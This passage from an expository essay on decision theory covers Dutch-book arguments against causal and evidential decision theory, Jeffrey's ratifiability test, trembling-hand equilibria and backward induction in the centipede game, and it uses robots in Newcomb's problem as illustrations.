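1. Just before the choice, he sells the agent a contract for 2d. If the agent performs *a*, the contract pays cdt(a) minus the utility that the agent actually gets. Otherwise it pays nothing.
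2. The agent hasn't started to evaluate its options, so it uses its ordinary probabilities and values the contract at P(a) × (cdt(a) − edt(a)). It buys as long as 2d is less than this.
3. While the agent is choosing, the bookmaker offers to buy the contract back for d.
4. When the agent considers *a*, it expects to get cdt(a), so the contract seems to be worth nothing. When it considers any other act, the contract is void. It therefore sells the contract whatever it chooses, and loses d.

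If edt(a) is higher, the contract pays the reverse difference. For the two paths, the gap is about 999 and the probability of going right is about one in a million, so the contract is worth about 0.001. The bookmaker could sell it for 0.0008 and buy it back for 0.0004.

The argument depends heavily on the assumption that the agent might perform *a*. A two-boxer who is certain that she will take both boxes agrees with EDT about what two-boxing will bring her and disagrees only about one-boxing. She gives one-boxing a probability of zero, so the bookmaker has no bet to sell her. Demski accepts this but thinks that realistic agents are rarely certain of what they will do.

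It also matters where the probability comes from. Critics point out that if an agent would perform *a* only through forced exploration, the contract has value only in games where the agent's preferred choice doesn't go through. An agent that sells it while making its preferred choice may have overlooked those games. As with the smaller bets, an EDT robot that is about to go left would make the same mistake. Demski answers that CDT should advise every agent well, including those that explore, and that here it recommends a sure loss. But EDT gives the same bad advice here. The argument separates the theories only when the agent might *choose* *a* rather than be forced into it. An EDT agent that chose *a* would then keep the contract, while a CDT agent would sell it.

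Another objection is that the agent changes its mind for a good reason, because by the time it sells, it knows more about what it will do. Demski replies that the agent has made no new observation, and that learning something can't justify a sale the agent would make whatever it learned.

Demski came to hold that the argument shows only that counterfactual and conditional expectations should agree, not that EDT is better than CDT. *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* adds that an agent shouldn't calculate its counterfactual expectations from its conditional ones, because in some logical puzzles the conditional ones would lead it to refuse a harmless act. On this view counterfactuals are partly subjective, like probabilities, though they should come to match conditional expectations in the situations an agent actually faces.

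### Two boxes for sale

Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, developed a similar argument that doesn't depend on accidents. A seller offers two boxes at $1 each, and a buyer may take one of them or neither. The day before, the seller put $3 into each box that she predicted the buyer would not take. Her predictions are right 75% of the time. A buyer who takes a box therefore finds money in it only 25% of the time, and on average he loses

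$1 − 0.25 × $3 = $0.25

EDT recommends buying nothing. To see what CDT recommends, let p₁ and p₂ be the buyer's probabilities that the seller predicted he would take the first or the second box, and p₀ his probability that she predicted neither. The first box contains money with probability p₀ + p₂, and the second with probability p₀ + p₁. These probabilities sum to 1 + p₀, so at least one is 1/2 or more. By CDT's calculation, buying that box is worth at least 0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50, so the buyer takes it. Once he has paid, he agrees with the seller that the box is probably empty.

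Unlike the two-boxer, he can't escape by being certain of his choice. If he were sure that he would take the first box, he would expect the money to be in the second and would want to switch.

Oesterheld and Conitzer add an earlier choice to turn the expected loss into a certain one. The seller makes her prediction on Sunday and will offer the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday she offers to call off the sale for $0.20. A buyer who follows CDT knows that he will buy a box on Tuesday and expects to lose $0.25 on it. On Monday he regards that purchase as he would regard anyone else's, so he pays the $0.20. He could have kept all his money by refusing both offers. An EDT agent who knew that he would follow CDT on Tuesday would also pay, which suggests that Tuesday's choice causes the loss.

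The seller needs to predict the buyer only slightly better than chance. This matters because a causal theorist might doubt that anyone could predict the buyer well enough. If the seller is right with probability 1/2 + ε, she can make a profit by putting between $2 and $2/(1 − 2ε) in the boxes. At 51% accuracy, the upper limit is about $2.04. Oesterheld and Conitzer mention an online program that plays rock-paper-scissors and had reportedly won 61% more rounds than it lost, over about 2.2 million rounds against people. If the buyer is a deterministic computer program and the seller has its source code, she can predict it perfectly.

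The buyer could toss a coin to decide which box to take, but CDT never strictly prefers this to buying the better-looking box. A seller who could see him toss the coin might also respond by emptying both boxes.

Causal theorists can also point out that an agent's view often changes over time without irrationality. A follower of CDT would pay to become a one-boxer before the predictor examines her, but would take both boxes afterwards. Oesterheld and Conitzer accept this because she loses her influence over the forecast at the examination. The seller made her prediction on Sunday, so the agent loses no such influence between Monday and Tuesday.

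Some changes to CDT would help. If the buyer could follow on Tuesday the policy that looked best on Monday, he would refuse to pay the $0.20, but he would still lose money on average in the version with only one choice. If he must choose a ratifiable act, one that still looks best once he assumes he has decided on it, he has no acceptable option unless he can randomize. Oesterheld and Conitzer also consider giving the buyer several sets of probabilities and having him judge each box by the least favourable set. He would then buy neither box, and he would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

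*A Dutch book for CDT thirders* (2020) reaches a similar verdict on CDT using the Sleeping Beauty problem. The problem is how confident a person should be in the result of a coin toss that determines how often she is woken, with no memory of earlier wakings. The paper combines a new Dutch book with an older one to show that followers of CDT lose whichever of the two standard answers they give. Its diagnosis is that CDT lets outcomes that the agent knows are impossible influence her choice. This fits the traveller, who, when choosing, gives weight to an escape that a perfect prediction rules out.

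### Agents who follow EDT can lose money too

Soares and Fallenstein describe a researcher who could extract far more money from a follower of EDT. An artificial agent trades on the stock market and thinks there is a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million. The researcher knows whether there will be a scandal and can predict the agent perfectly. She sends it a message in just two cases: if there is no scandal and the agent will pay her $100 million, or if there is a scandal and the agent will refuse. The message asks for the money and explains all this.

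Once the message has arrived, paying means that there is no scandal and the agent loses $100 million, while refusing means that there is one and it loses $150 million. EDT therefore recommends paying, although the payment does nothing to prevent a scandal. An agent that would pay gets the message whenever there is no scandal, and its average loss, including the scandals, is

0.996 × $100 million + 0.004 × $150 million = $100.2 million

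An agent that would refuse loses only the $150 million from an actual scandal, or $0.6 million on average. CDT recommends refusing.

*Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?* (Weatherson 2024) describes another case, with choices at more than one time, in which followers of EDT predictably do worse than followers of CDT. Weatherson thinks such cases exist for almost any pair of theories, so a higher average return in one kind of problem proves little. A sure loss is harder to dismiss than a low average, but the bets on the cosmic ray produce a sure loss under both theories.

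## Slips between deciding and acting

EDT has trouble with the cosmic ray because it treats the robot's act as evidence about everything that could have produced it, including damage. Richard Jeffrey, whose *The Logic of Decision* is the classic statement of EDT, tried to separate the act from the decision that normally leads to it. In the book's second edition (1983), he proposed that an agent should suppose she has finally decided on an act and then ask whether performing it still looks best. If it does, the act is ratifiable. Jeffrey hoped this test would make EDT recommend two-boxing without appealing to causes.

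### Jeffrey's test

Sobel (1986), in *Metatickles and Ratificationism*, writes a* for the decision to do a. An act a is ratifiable if, for every alternative b,

Des(a | a*) ≥ Des(b | a*)

Des stands for desirability, Jeffrey's name for the value EDT gives an act. Here the agent calculates it as if she already knew her decision:

Des(b | a*) = Σ P(o | b and a*) × U(o)

The right-hand side of the inequality is about an agent who decides on one act and performs another. Jeffrey's examples include a stroke that stops a prisoner from confessing as he had decided to, and a secretly administered truth drug that makes him confess after he had decided not to. A change of mind doesn't count, because the decision is assumed to be final. So Chappell's player who has a late change of heart has made a new decision, while a ray that corrupts the command on its way to the robot's arm causes a slip.

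In Newcomb's problem, suppose the forecast matches the player's *decision* 99% of the time, and that slips have nothing to do with the forecast. If she has decided on one box, the opaque box is 99% likely to be full, whatever she then does. Taking one box is worth $990,000 and taking both is worth $991,000, so one-boxing isn't ratifiable. If she has decided on both, the opaque box is only 1% likely to be full. Taking one is then worth $10,000 and taking both $11,000, so two-boxing is ratifiable. These figures match CDT's for a player who is nearly sure what she will do, but Jeffrey gets them from conditional probabilities alone.

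The result depends on what the predictor forecasts. If she also foresees slips, her forecast matches the *performance* 99% of the time, and knowing the decision adds no information.

| Decision | Performance | Value if the forecast follows the decision | Value if the forecast follows the performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| One box | Takes one | $990,000 | $990,000 |
| One box | Takes both | $991,000 | $11,000 |
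| Both boxes | Takes one | $10,000 | $990,000 |
| Both boxes | Takes both | $11,000 | $11,000 |

In the last column, only one-boxing is ratifiable. This requires the predictor to foresee only a small fraction of slips. Suppose she is always right about decisions and also foresees a fraction f of slips. If a player has decided on one box, taking both is worth $1,001,000 − $1,000,000f, while taking one is worth $1,000,000. If a player has decided on both, taking one is worth $1,000,000f, while taking both is worth $1,000. So two-boxing is the only ratifiable act if f is below 0.001, and one-boxing is the only one if f is above it. This holds however rare slips are, even if they happen one time in a billion.

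### What causes the slips

Jeffrey gave up the test because of a similar case, which the philosopher Bas van Fraassen suggested to him. Two prisoners who think alike each decide whether to confess. If both confess, they each serve four years, and if both stay silent, they each serve one. If only one confesses, he goes free and the other serves ten. Each is nearly sure that the other will do what he himself decides to do.

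If the prisoners slip independently of each other, only confessing is ratifiable. A prisoner who has decided to confess expects his partner to confess too, so he faces four years if he confesses and ten if he slips and stays silent. If he has decided to stay silent, he expects his partner to do the same, so he would go free if he slipped and confessed. Jeffrey thought confessing was the right answer.

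In van Fraassen's version, whatever makes one prisoner slip is likely to make the other slip in the same way. A prisoner who decides to confess but stays silent can expect his partner to stay silent too, and to serve one year instead of four. So silence is ratifiable and confessing no longer is, although neither prisoner can influence the other. Jeffrey still thought they should confess.

Sobel doubts that the case is plausible, since a stroke or a dose of truth drug is unlikely to affect both prisoners at once. That seems right for people in separate cells, but it is less clear for machines. If the predictor runs a copy of the robot's program on the same faulty firmware, one defect could make the robot and the copy slip in the same way, though a cosmic ray would probably hit only one.

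Sobel's own counterexample doesn't need coordinated accidents. A man in a cinema wants popcorn but is nearly sure it has sold out. He believes the cinema flashes a subliminal signal when, and only when, there is popcorn, and that he is so suggestible that he will almost certainly go to buy some if the signal is flashed and stay in his seat if it isn't. Going is very good if there is popcorn and very bad if there isn't. Since he is nearly sure there is none, he should stay in his seat.

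By Jeffrey's test he should go, because going is ratifiable and staying isn't. If he has decided to go, there is probably popcorn, and the things that could stop him, such as a stroke, have no connection with the supply, so going looks better. If he has decided to stay but finds himself walking to the lobby anyway, the most likely explanation is that the signal affected him, which means there is popcorn. Going therefore looks better on that supposition too. The test favors going because the slips in the two directions have different causes.

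### The committed two-boxer

Harold Noonan uses the same interval between decision and act to argue for one-boxing. In *Two-boxing is irrational*, he calls an agent "committed" if she believes she will do something because she has decided to, but hasn't done it yet. He asks what a committed two-boxer could give as her aim.

An agent who has decided to take both boxes can't explain her choice by saying that she wants the most money, because she has believed all along that one-boxers get more. She might say that she wants more than nothing, since she now expects the opaque box to be empty. But Noonan thinks she can't deny that she will also get more than nothing if she takes one box. Her evidence always pointed to a million for one-boxers, and on his account her decision hasn't lowered the probability of a million given one-boxing. That probability is as high as before unless she is certain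 that she will carry out her decision, in which case it is undefined.

That leaves the aim of getting more than she *would* get by one-boxing. Noonan holds that an aim that can only be stated with a "would" justifies an act only if, together with the agent's beliefs, it leads to a plain aim, one that can be stated without a "would". He imagines a businessman obsessed with outdoing a rival. If the rival would have made $1 million from a deal, the businessman acquires the plain aim of making more than $1 million, which rules out an easy deal worth $900,000. The two-boxer's corresponding plain aim is to make more than nothing, and she can't show that two-boxing serves this aim better. The committed one-boxer avoids this problem because he aims to get a million. Noonan concludes that two-boxing is irrational.

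A two-boxer can reject the principle about aims and say that she only wants to get more than she otherwise would, but she may not need to. Noonan's claim that the probability stays as high as before assumes that the forecast tracks what she does. If it tracks what she decides, then once she has decided on both boxes, the chance of a million given that she takes only one falls to 1%, because taking one would be a slip that the predictor didn't foresee. She then has a plain aim that favours two-boxing and can be stated without any "would", since she will probably get $1,000 if she takes both boxes and nothing if she takes one.

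If she is certain that she won't slip, the probability is undefined. Noonan is right that she then can't deny that one-boxing will bring her a million, but she has no grounds for asserting it either. I think his argument needs more than this, since he wants the aim of getting more than nothing to count equally for both acts.

### The assassin's trembling hand

If the forecast follows decisions, two-boxing looks better than one-boxing whichever decision the player supposes she has made. In other problems, each decision undermines itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a case from Andy Egan, one of several to which James Joyce has responded, in which an assassin is deciding whether to shoot. He knows that pulling the trigger would be evidence of a brain lesion that ruins his aim. The lesion might, for example, steady people's nerves, making them more willing to fire, but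 cause their hands to tremble at the last moment.

Suppose a hit is worth 10, a miss −30 and holding fire 0. Shooters with the lesion always miss, and those without it always hit. The lesion is present in 90% of those who decide to fire and 10% of those who decide to hold fire. Assume for now that slips are unrelated to the lesion.

| Decision | Chance of the lesion | Value of firing | Value of holding fire |
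|---|---|---|---|
| Fire | 90% | −26 | 0 |
| Hold fire | 10% | 6 | 0 |

Neither act is ratifiable, because if he decides to fire, he should wish he hadn't, and if he decides to hold fire, firing looks better. CDT's advice depends on how likely he thinks he is to fire, and following the advice changes that likelihood. If he thinks he is 50% likely to fire, the lesion is also 50% likely and firing is worth −10, so he begins to lean towards holding fire. As he does, the lesion becomes less likely and firing becomes more attractive. The two options are equally good when he is 18.75% likely to fire and the lesion is 25% likely.

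Joyce and Frank Arntzenius both hold that rational deliberation can end in a balance like this, with probabilities for the acts instead of a choice between them. If the assassin then fires, he will immediately expect to have missed and regret firing. Arntzenius takes this regret to count against firing, but Joyce denies that it makes the act irrational. Joyce thinks the assassin should judge his options by the evidence he has when he finishes deliberating, and at that point they are equally good.

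Others think deliberation ought to settle on an act. Wedgwood, in *Gandalf's Solution to the Newcomb Problem*, discusses another of Egan's cases, in which a button kills all psychopaths and almost nobody else would press it. Neither pressing nor refraining is ratifiable, but Wedgwood finds it obvious that a person who wants to live should refrain. He concludes that a rational choice doesn't have to be ratifiable.

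Ratifiability can also come in degrees. J. Dmitri Gallow and David Barnett propose comparing how much an agent would gain or lose by sticking to each decision. Sticking to "fire" leaves the assassin worse off by 26 than the alternative would, while sticking to "hold fire" leaves him worse off by only 6, so he should hold fire. In Newcomb's problem, sticking to two-boxing gains $1,000 and sticking to one-boxing loses $1,000, so this version still favours two-boxing. Jack Spencer objects that the proposal sometimes forbids an act that the agent is going to perform and that has better prospects than any other.

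The only ratifiable option may even be a bad one. In *Back to ratificationism?*, Schwarz adapts an example from Brian Skyrms in which the chooser can open a black box, open a white box, or decline both and receive one cent. If a nearly perfect predictor expected her to open the black box, the black box contains $2 and the white box $1 million. If it expected her to open the white box, the white box contains $1 and the black box $1,000. If it expected her to decline, both boxes are empty. Declining is the only ratifiable option, because someone who has decided to decline expects both boxes to be empty. But opening a box would almost certainly bring her at least a dollar.

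The trembling hand in the assassin's case isn't a slip in Jeffrey's sense, since the assassin still pulls the trigger as he decided to. But the lesion might also make fingers twitch, and nearly every accidental shot might come from someone who has it. In that case, if the assassin decides to hold fire and the gun goes off anyway, he almost certainly has the lesion and has missed. Given a decision to hold fire, firing is then worth about −30, so holding fire becomes ratifiable by Jeffrey's test, however rare the twitches are. The decision is now stable, but only because a twitch would be evidence that he has the lesion.

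### Agents who never slip

An agent who is certain she will carry out her decisions assigns zero probability to deciding on one act and performing another. Des(b | a*) is then 0/0 for every alternative b, so she can't apply Jeffrey's test.

Jeffrey could reply that nobody is in this position. His later chapter *Decision* describes choosing an act as bringing its probability close to one, since a person can always bungle the attempt. The robot's one-in-a-billion chance of being struck by a ray also gives it defined values. But those values come entirely from games in which a ray has struck, so the cost of repairs distorts Jeffrey's test as it distorted EDT. If the predictor reads only dispositions and repairs cost more than $1,000, one-boxing becomes ratifiable.

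Skyrms (1990), in *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision*, notes that when the probability of the chosen act stays below one, a misleading correlation between acts and states can survive to the end of deliberation, as it does in van Fraassen's case. So the slips that Jeffrey's test needs for its comparison can also bring back the problem he was trying to remove. In *Decision*, Jeffrey says that ratifiability "proved to break down in certain cases" and argues instead that Newcomb's problem isn't a real decision problem.

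Skyrms's own definition does without slips. The agent uses the supposed act only to update her probabilities for the states she can't influence, written k, and then evaluates every option with those probabilities:

U(b | a) = Σ P(k | a) × U(b and k)

An act a is ratifiable if U(a | a) is at least as great as U(b | a) for every b. In Newcomb's problem, the player supposes that she one-boxes, concludes that the box is 99% likely to be full, and finds that two-boxing would be worth $991,000. She never has to imagine deciding on one box and taking both, so two-boxing is the only ratifiable act even if the predictor foresees slips. In the cinema case, going is ratifiable, but so is staying, because a man who supposes that he stays concludes that there is no popcorn to go for.

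But this version needs a list of the states the agent can't influence, and making the list takes causal judgment. Skyrms points out that anyone with the list can simply maximize causal expected utility. Joyce likewise argues that the motivation for ratifiability was causal all along, so Jeffrey can't use the test to get a purely evidential theory that recommends two-boxing.

Schwarz, following Brian Hedden and others, is inclined to say that an agent's real options are her decisions. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's example, driving through a flooded road would save time, but *deciding* to drive through may be a bad idea, because the water may be deep enough to swamp the car. If the options are decisions, a slip is one possible outcome of a decision, with its ordinary probability. For a causal theorist who holds the contents of the box fixed, deciding on both boxes is then worth $1,000 × (1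 − 2e) more than deciding on one, where e is the chance of a slip. This also works for an agent that never slips, for whom e is zero.

The possibility of a slip between deciding and acting doesn't help an evidential theorist evaluate the decisions of a robot that is certain what it will *decide*. The robot may allow for a ray that moves its arm and still assign zero probability to its program selecting both boxes. The value of that decision is then undefined under EDT, however often rays strike. A causal theorist can give it a value, but only by supposing that the robot reached a decision it was certain not to reach.

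## Trembling hands and moves that should never happen

In Newcomb's problem, the predictor has left before the player chooses, so nobody has to respond to a surprising act. But when players take turns, each has to plan a reply to moves that, according to the theory of rational play, no rational player would make.

Such plans matter even if nobody ever uses them. In *Rationality and Backward Induction*, Binmore points out that a rational player stays on course because of what she thinks would happen if she left it. A theory that tells her to stay on course therefore has to describe how the others would respond if she didn't. But leaving it would be irrational, and Binmore thinks the others would be foolish to ignore that when planning their response.

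Drew Fudenberg and Jean Tirole argued that events of probability zero are irrelevant to a lone decision maker, whereas in a game it matters what would happen if a player played differently. Stalnaker, in *Knowledge, Belief and Counterfactual Reasoning in Games*, replies that any such contrast results only from how people happen to have formulated decision theory and game theory. EDT's trouble with acts of probability zero suggests that he is right.

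### An empty threat

A small game shows the problem. Player 1 chooses Out or In. Out ends the game and pays each player 2. If player 1 chooses In, player 2 then chooses Left, which pays 3 to player 1 and 1 to player 2, or Right, which pays both nothing.

A strategy is a complete plan, with a choice for every point at which the player might have to move. In a Nash equilibrium, no player can do better by changing only her own strategy. If neither player randomizes, this game has two:

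- Player 1 chooses In and player 2 plans Left. They get 3 and 1.
- Player 1 chooses Out and player 2 plans Right. They get 2 each.

In the equilibrium with Out, player 1 stays out because player 2 threatens to answer In with Right, which would give her nothing. As long as she stays out, player 2 gets 2 whatever he plans. If she chose In, carrying out the threat would lower his payoff by 1. This loss doesn't rule out the Nash equilibrium because player 2 never has to move in it.

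The economist Reinhard Selten (1975), in *Reexamination of the perfectness concept for equilibrium points in extensive games*, proposed a remedy, the trembling hand. Suppose player 1 means to choose Out but, with a small probability ε, chooses In by mistake. Player 2's plans are then worth:

- Left: (1 − ε) × 2 + ε × 1 = 2 − ε
- Right: (1 − ε) × 2 + ε × 0 = 2 − 2ε

Left is better by ε, so any chance of a mistake, however small, removes the threat, and player 1 can expect Left. If player 2 plays Right by mistake with probability δ, In is worth 3 × (1 − δ) to player 1, which is more than 2 as long as δ is below one third.

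To define perfect equilibrium in general, replace each player's strategy sᵢ with

(1 − δᵢ)sᵢ + δᵢσᵢ

Here δᵢ is a small positive number and σᵢ is a random mixture that gives every strategy some chance. A set of strategies is a perfect equilibrium if, for some choice of mixtures, equilibria of these disturbed games approach it as every δᵢ shrinks to zero. A player who moves more than once trembles independently at each move. Like forced exploration, the trembles give every move a positive probability, but they are only a test of the equilibrium, and their probability falls to zero in the limit.

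A simpler test, called subgame perfection, also removes the threat. It requires the strategies to form an equilibrium in every subgame, meaning whatever remains of the game from some point on. Rasmusen (2014), in *Dynamic Games with Incomplete Information*, gives a market-entry game in which the established firm never gains by fighting a newcomer, but the test rules nothing out because the only subgame is the whole game. Trembles still rule out the threat to fight, because they give the established firm some chance of having to carry it out.

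Trembles also affect moves that players expect. If Out gave player 1 a payoff of 3 in the small game, she would get the same from Out as from In followed by Left. Any chance that player 2 slips to Right, however small, would then make Out better. In longer games, a player may also worry about her own later slips. Blume and Meier (2019), in *Perfect Quasi-Perfect Equilibrium*, note that strategies can then pass Selten's test even if they are never better than some alternative and sometimes worse. A variant called quasi-perfect equilibrium avoids this because each player allows for the others' trembles but not her own.

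### A slip or a habit

In the small game, player 2 doesn't need to know why player 1 chose In, because he has the last move and Left gives him a higher payoff whether her hand slipped or she is reckless. The reason matters if she will move again.

Suppose an ordinary player deviates from the rational move by mistake with probability 0.01, independently each time. Suppose also that one player in a thousand always deviates. After n deviations in a row, the probability that the player is one who always deviates is

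0.001 / (0.001 + 0.999 × 0.01ⁿ)

| Deviations so far | Chance that she always deviates | Chance that her next move is a deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 1.1% |
| 1 | 9% | 10% |
| 2 | 91% | 91% |
| 3 | 99.9% | 99.9% |

A single deviation is probably a slip, but a second one probably means that the agent has a habit of deviating. An observer who kept assuming that trembles are independent would still put the chance of another deviation at 1%, however many had already occurred.

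Making slips rarer doesn't help that observer. If ordinary players slip only once in a million moves and one player in a thousand always deviates, a player seen to deviate once is 99.9% likely to be a habitual deviator. A slip is the better explanation of a single deviation only if slips are more common than habitual deviators. Selten's test ensures this by leaving habitual deviators out.

A surprising move may also come from a sensible plan that the other players hadn't considered. A player who turns down a certain payoff of 2 may be expecting 3. Battigalli and De Vito (2021), in *Beliefs, Plans, and Perceived Intentions in Dynamic Games*, distinguish two ways of interpreting such moves. In backward-induction thinking, players treat an unexpected move as a one-off departure from a rational plan and expect no further departures. In forward-induction thinking, they treat it as part of a different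 rational plan if they can.

Most formal models of players' beliefs can't express this difference, because they don't separate what a player plans from what she does. Battigalli and De Vito represent a plan as the player's beliefs about her own behaviour, which her actual behaviour may not match. They prove that, in games where everyone sees every move and no relevant payoffs tie, players make backward-induction plans if two conditions hold and all players believe, whatever happens, that they hold. The conditions are that everyone plans optimally and that everyone believes the others will stick to their plans *from now on*, even if they have just departed from them.

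### The centipede game

Rosenthal introduced the best-known test of such reasoning in 1981, and it later became known as the centipede game. Ann and Bob take turns, and each can leave, which ends the game, or stay in. With payoffs from Aumann (1998), in *On the Centipede Game*, a version with six moves looks like this:

| Move | Who can leave | Ann gets | Bob gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ann | 2 | 1 |
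| 2 | Bob | 1 | 4 |
| 3 | Ann | 4 | 3 |
| 4 | Bob | 3 | 6 |
| 5 | Ann | 6 | 5 |
| 6 | Bob | 5 | 8 |
| Nobody leaves | | 8 | 7 |

Backward induction solves the game by starting from the last move. At move 6, Bob would leave, because 8 is more than 7. At move 5, Ann would leave for 6, since staying in would bring her only 5. The same reasoning applies at every earlier move, so Ann leaves at move 1. She gets 2 and Bob gets 1, although both would have got more if they had stayed in until move 3.

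If Ann stays in at move 1, Bob has to interpret her move. If he treats it as an independent slip, he expects her to leave at move 3, so he leaves at move 2 and takes his 4.

Now suppose that he uses the probabilities in the earlier table, with "always deviates" meaning "always stays in". After one surprise he thinks Ann has a 10% chance of staying in at move 3. Staying in himself is worth about 3.5, so he still leaves. But suppose that his own hand slips and he stays in, and then Ann stays in again. He is now 91% sure that she will stay in at move 5. If he leaves at move 4 he gets 6, and if he waits until move 6 he can expect about

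0.91 × 8 + 0.09 × 5 ≈ 7.7

So he should stay in. The advice from backward induction survived one surprise but not two.

This calculation assumes that an ordinary Ann stays in at move 3 only by mistake. If she can foresee how Bob will reason, she has a good reason to stay in deliberately, because she can then leave at move 5 with 6 instead of leaving at move 3 with 4. But if every ordinary Ann did this, Bob would learn nothing new from seeing her stay in at move 3. He would still think it only 9% likely that she always stays in, so he would expect about 5.3 from waiting and would leave at move 4. An ordinary Ann would then regret having stayed in. How much a deviation reveals about a player's character therefore depends on what ordinary players do, and that depends on how others will interpret a deviation.

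### Common knowledge of rationality

Perhaps the trouble comes from allowing strange characters at all. Game theorists often assume that the players' rationality is common knowledge, meaning that every player is rational, every player knows this, every player knows that every player knows it, and so on. *Backward Induction without Common Knowledge* (1988), by Cristina Bicchieri, is one of several works that find a paradox in this assumption.

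The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* explains the argument with a centipede game of three moves. Ann will leave at once if four things are true:

1. Both players are rational.
2. Bob knows that Ann is rational.
3. Ann knows that Bob is rational.
4. Ann knows that Bob knows that she is rational.

Suppose Bob also knows what Ann knows. He can then work out that she will leave at move 1, so if she stays in, something he thought he knew must be false. But the argument for leaving at move 1 depends on what Bob would do at move 2, and if he reaches move 2, he can no longer hold all the beliefs attributed to him in the argument.

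He also can't tell which belief to give up. John Broome and Wlodek Rabinowicz observe in *Backwards induction in the centipede game* (1999) that he might doubt Ann's rationality, her belief that he is rational, or some further belief about what each believes of the other. He may expect her to stay in again if he decides that she is irrational, but he should expect her to leave at move 3 if he decides that she is rational and has misjudged him.

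Robert Aumann nevertheless proved, in *Backward induction and common knowledge of rationality* (1995), that common knowledge of rationality at the start of a game leads to the backward-induction outcome in every game where players see all earlier moves. His proof uses what he called *substantive* rationality, which means that a player would act rationally at each of her possible moves, including those she knows she will never have to make.

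In *Counterfactuals in wonderland*, Samet (2005) explains what keeps Aumann's players from deviating. Each player knows that if she deviated, everyone would follow backward induction from then on, and she would do worse. They would follow backward induction because their common knowledge of rationality would still hold for the rest of the game, even though her deviation had just violated it. Samet compares the players to Humpty Dumpty, who is sure he won't fall off his wall and also sure that the King's men would put him back if he did.

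Binmore objects to this from the other direction. Aumann had insisted that his conclusions say nothing about what players would do away from the backward-induction path. Binmore answers that they then say nothing about whether staying on the path is rational either, because judging an act requires knowing what the alternatives would have brought. In the three-move game, Ann should stay in at move 1 if she thinks the chance that Bob would stay in too is above one third:

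1/3 × 4 + 2/3 × 1 = 2

Binmore points to an equilibrium in which Bob would stay in with probability one third. Ann leaves at once, but she would do equally well by staying in. Binmore argues that common knowledge of rationality gives us no reason to reject this equilibrium.

### A proof with fewer "woulds"

In his 1998 paper, Aumann tried to avoid the dispute. He showed that, for the centipede game, it is enough that players choose rationally at the moves they actually get to make. He proved this by considering the last move that play can reach while the players' rationality is common knowledge.

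Suppose the last move that play can reach is Ann's move 3. Then in some such case play reaches move 3, and everyone knows it will go no further. So when Bob stayed in at move 2, he knew that Ann would leave at move 3 and he would get 3. He could have had 4 by leaving, so he wasn't rational at a move he actually made, which contradicts the assumption. The same reasoning excludes every move after the first, so Ann must leave at once.

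The only remaining counterfactual, about what Bob would have got by leaving, is harmless because leaving ends the game and nobody has to interpret the move. But the proof doesn't work for every game. Aumann says that in general, rationality at the moves actually reached doesn't guarantee the backward-induction outcome.

It also doesn't fully answer Binmore. If Ann were 90% sure that Bob would stay in, she ought to stay in herself. The theorem implies only that her rationality and Bob's could not then be common knowledge, which doesn't give her a reason to think that Bob would leave. Binmore later argued, in *Interpreting Knowledge in the Backward Induction Problem* (2012), that Aumann's claim can be justified if we reinterpret "knowledge" suitably.

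### "If play reached this move"

At a round table in 1998, Aumann stated his theorem that common knowledge of substantive rationality implies backward induction. Robert Stalnaker then stated a theorem that it does not. Halpern, in *Substantive Rationality and Backward Induction*, shows that both theorems are correct. Aumann and Stalnaker agreed that a substantively rational player is one who would be rational at every possible move if play reached it, but they interpreted "if play reached it" differently.

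The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with a game of Halpern's in which the two players, Ann and Bob, have the same interests. Suppose each player gets 2 if Ann leaves at her first move, 1 if Bob leaves at his move, 0 if Ann leaves at her second move, and 3 if nobody leaves. By backward induction, both should stay in throughout.

Now suppose that Ann plans to leave at once, though she would stay in at her second move if she got there. Bob plans to leave if he gets to move. If Ann surprised him by staying in, he would begin to doubt that she would stay in again. If she left at her second move, they would both get nothing, so he can reasonably leave and take his 1. Ann knows this, so she can reasonably leave first and take her 2.

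Stalnaker judges Bob's plan by the beliefs Bob would have after the surprise, and so counts both players as rational at every move. They know this about each other, so their rationality is common knowledge, but they end up with 2 each instead of 3. Aumann judges Bob's plan by what Bob knows at the start. Bob already knows then that Ann would stay in at her second move, so planning to leave is a mistake.

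Aumann's Bob imagines Ann's first move much as a causal theorist imagines a small miracle. Her hand does something else, but everything he knew about her still holds. Stalnaker lets the surprise change Bob's opinion of her. His theorem requires only that a rational player's opinion may change, not that it should. *Belief revision in games* (Stalnaker 1998) makes the general point that rational choice in a game depends on players' policies for revising their beliefs after a surprise as well as on the beliefs themselves.

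Bob's low opinion of Ann is also self-sustaining, like the belief of the robot that always went left because it associated the right-hand path with cosmic rays. Ann leaves because Bob would distrust her if she stayed in, so he never finds out that she would have stayed in at the end.

### When an accident says nothing about character

Together, the two theorems show that even common knowledge of the players' rationality at the start doesn't determine how they should interpret a surprising move. Treating the move as an accident unconnected with character is a further assumption. It is consistent, and backward induction needs something close to it. In *A necessary and sufficient epistemic condition for playing backward induction*, Balkenborg and Winter work within Aumann's framework and find that backward induction requires each player to know that the players are rational at later moves, but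 not that they were rational at earlier ones.

The Stanford Encyclopedia calls this attitude acceptable after a single deviation but less so when deviations are frequent or systematic. The figures of 9% and 91% are consistent with this, but they also show that whether the attitude is acceptable after a single deviation depends on how common slips and strange characters are.

Stalnaker warns against confusing causal independence with evidential independence, so physics alone may not justify the assumption for the robot. A ray that strikes today doesn't make another more likely tomorrow, but an observer who sees only that the robot took both boxes must consider everything that could have caused it.

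Suppose rays make the robot take both boxes in one game in a billion. Its engineers have inspected it, but they allow a one-in-a-trillion chance that they missed a defect that makes it always take both. If it takes both boxes once, the defect is about 0.1% likely, so they can reasonably blame a ray. If it does so twice in a row, the defect is a million times more likely than two separate rays.

A third possibility is that a ray permanently alters the stored program, so that the robot takes both boxes from then on. Suppose one in ten of these rays does this. After the first surprising game, the robot has about a 10% chance of taking both boxes again. If it does, there is about a 99% chance that a single ray changed its disposition.

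## Whether there is a fact about what would have happened

When a robot unexpectedly takes both boxes, an observer can examine it and perhaps find out whether a ray or a defect was responsible. There is no accident to investigate when it takes one box as usual, but people still disagree about the sentence "If this reliable one-boxer had taken both boxes, the opaque box would have been full." A causal theorist will usually say that it is true and a backtracker that it is false. Both may be wrong, because there may be no fact that makes the sentence true or false.

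### Four complaints about one sentence

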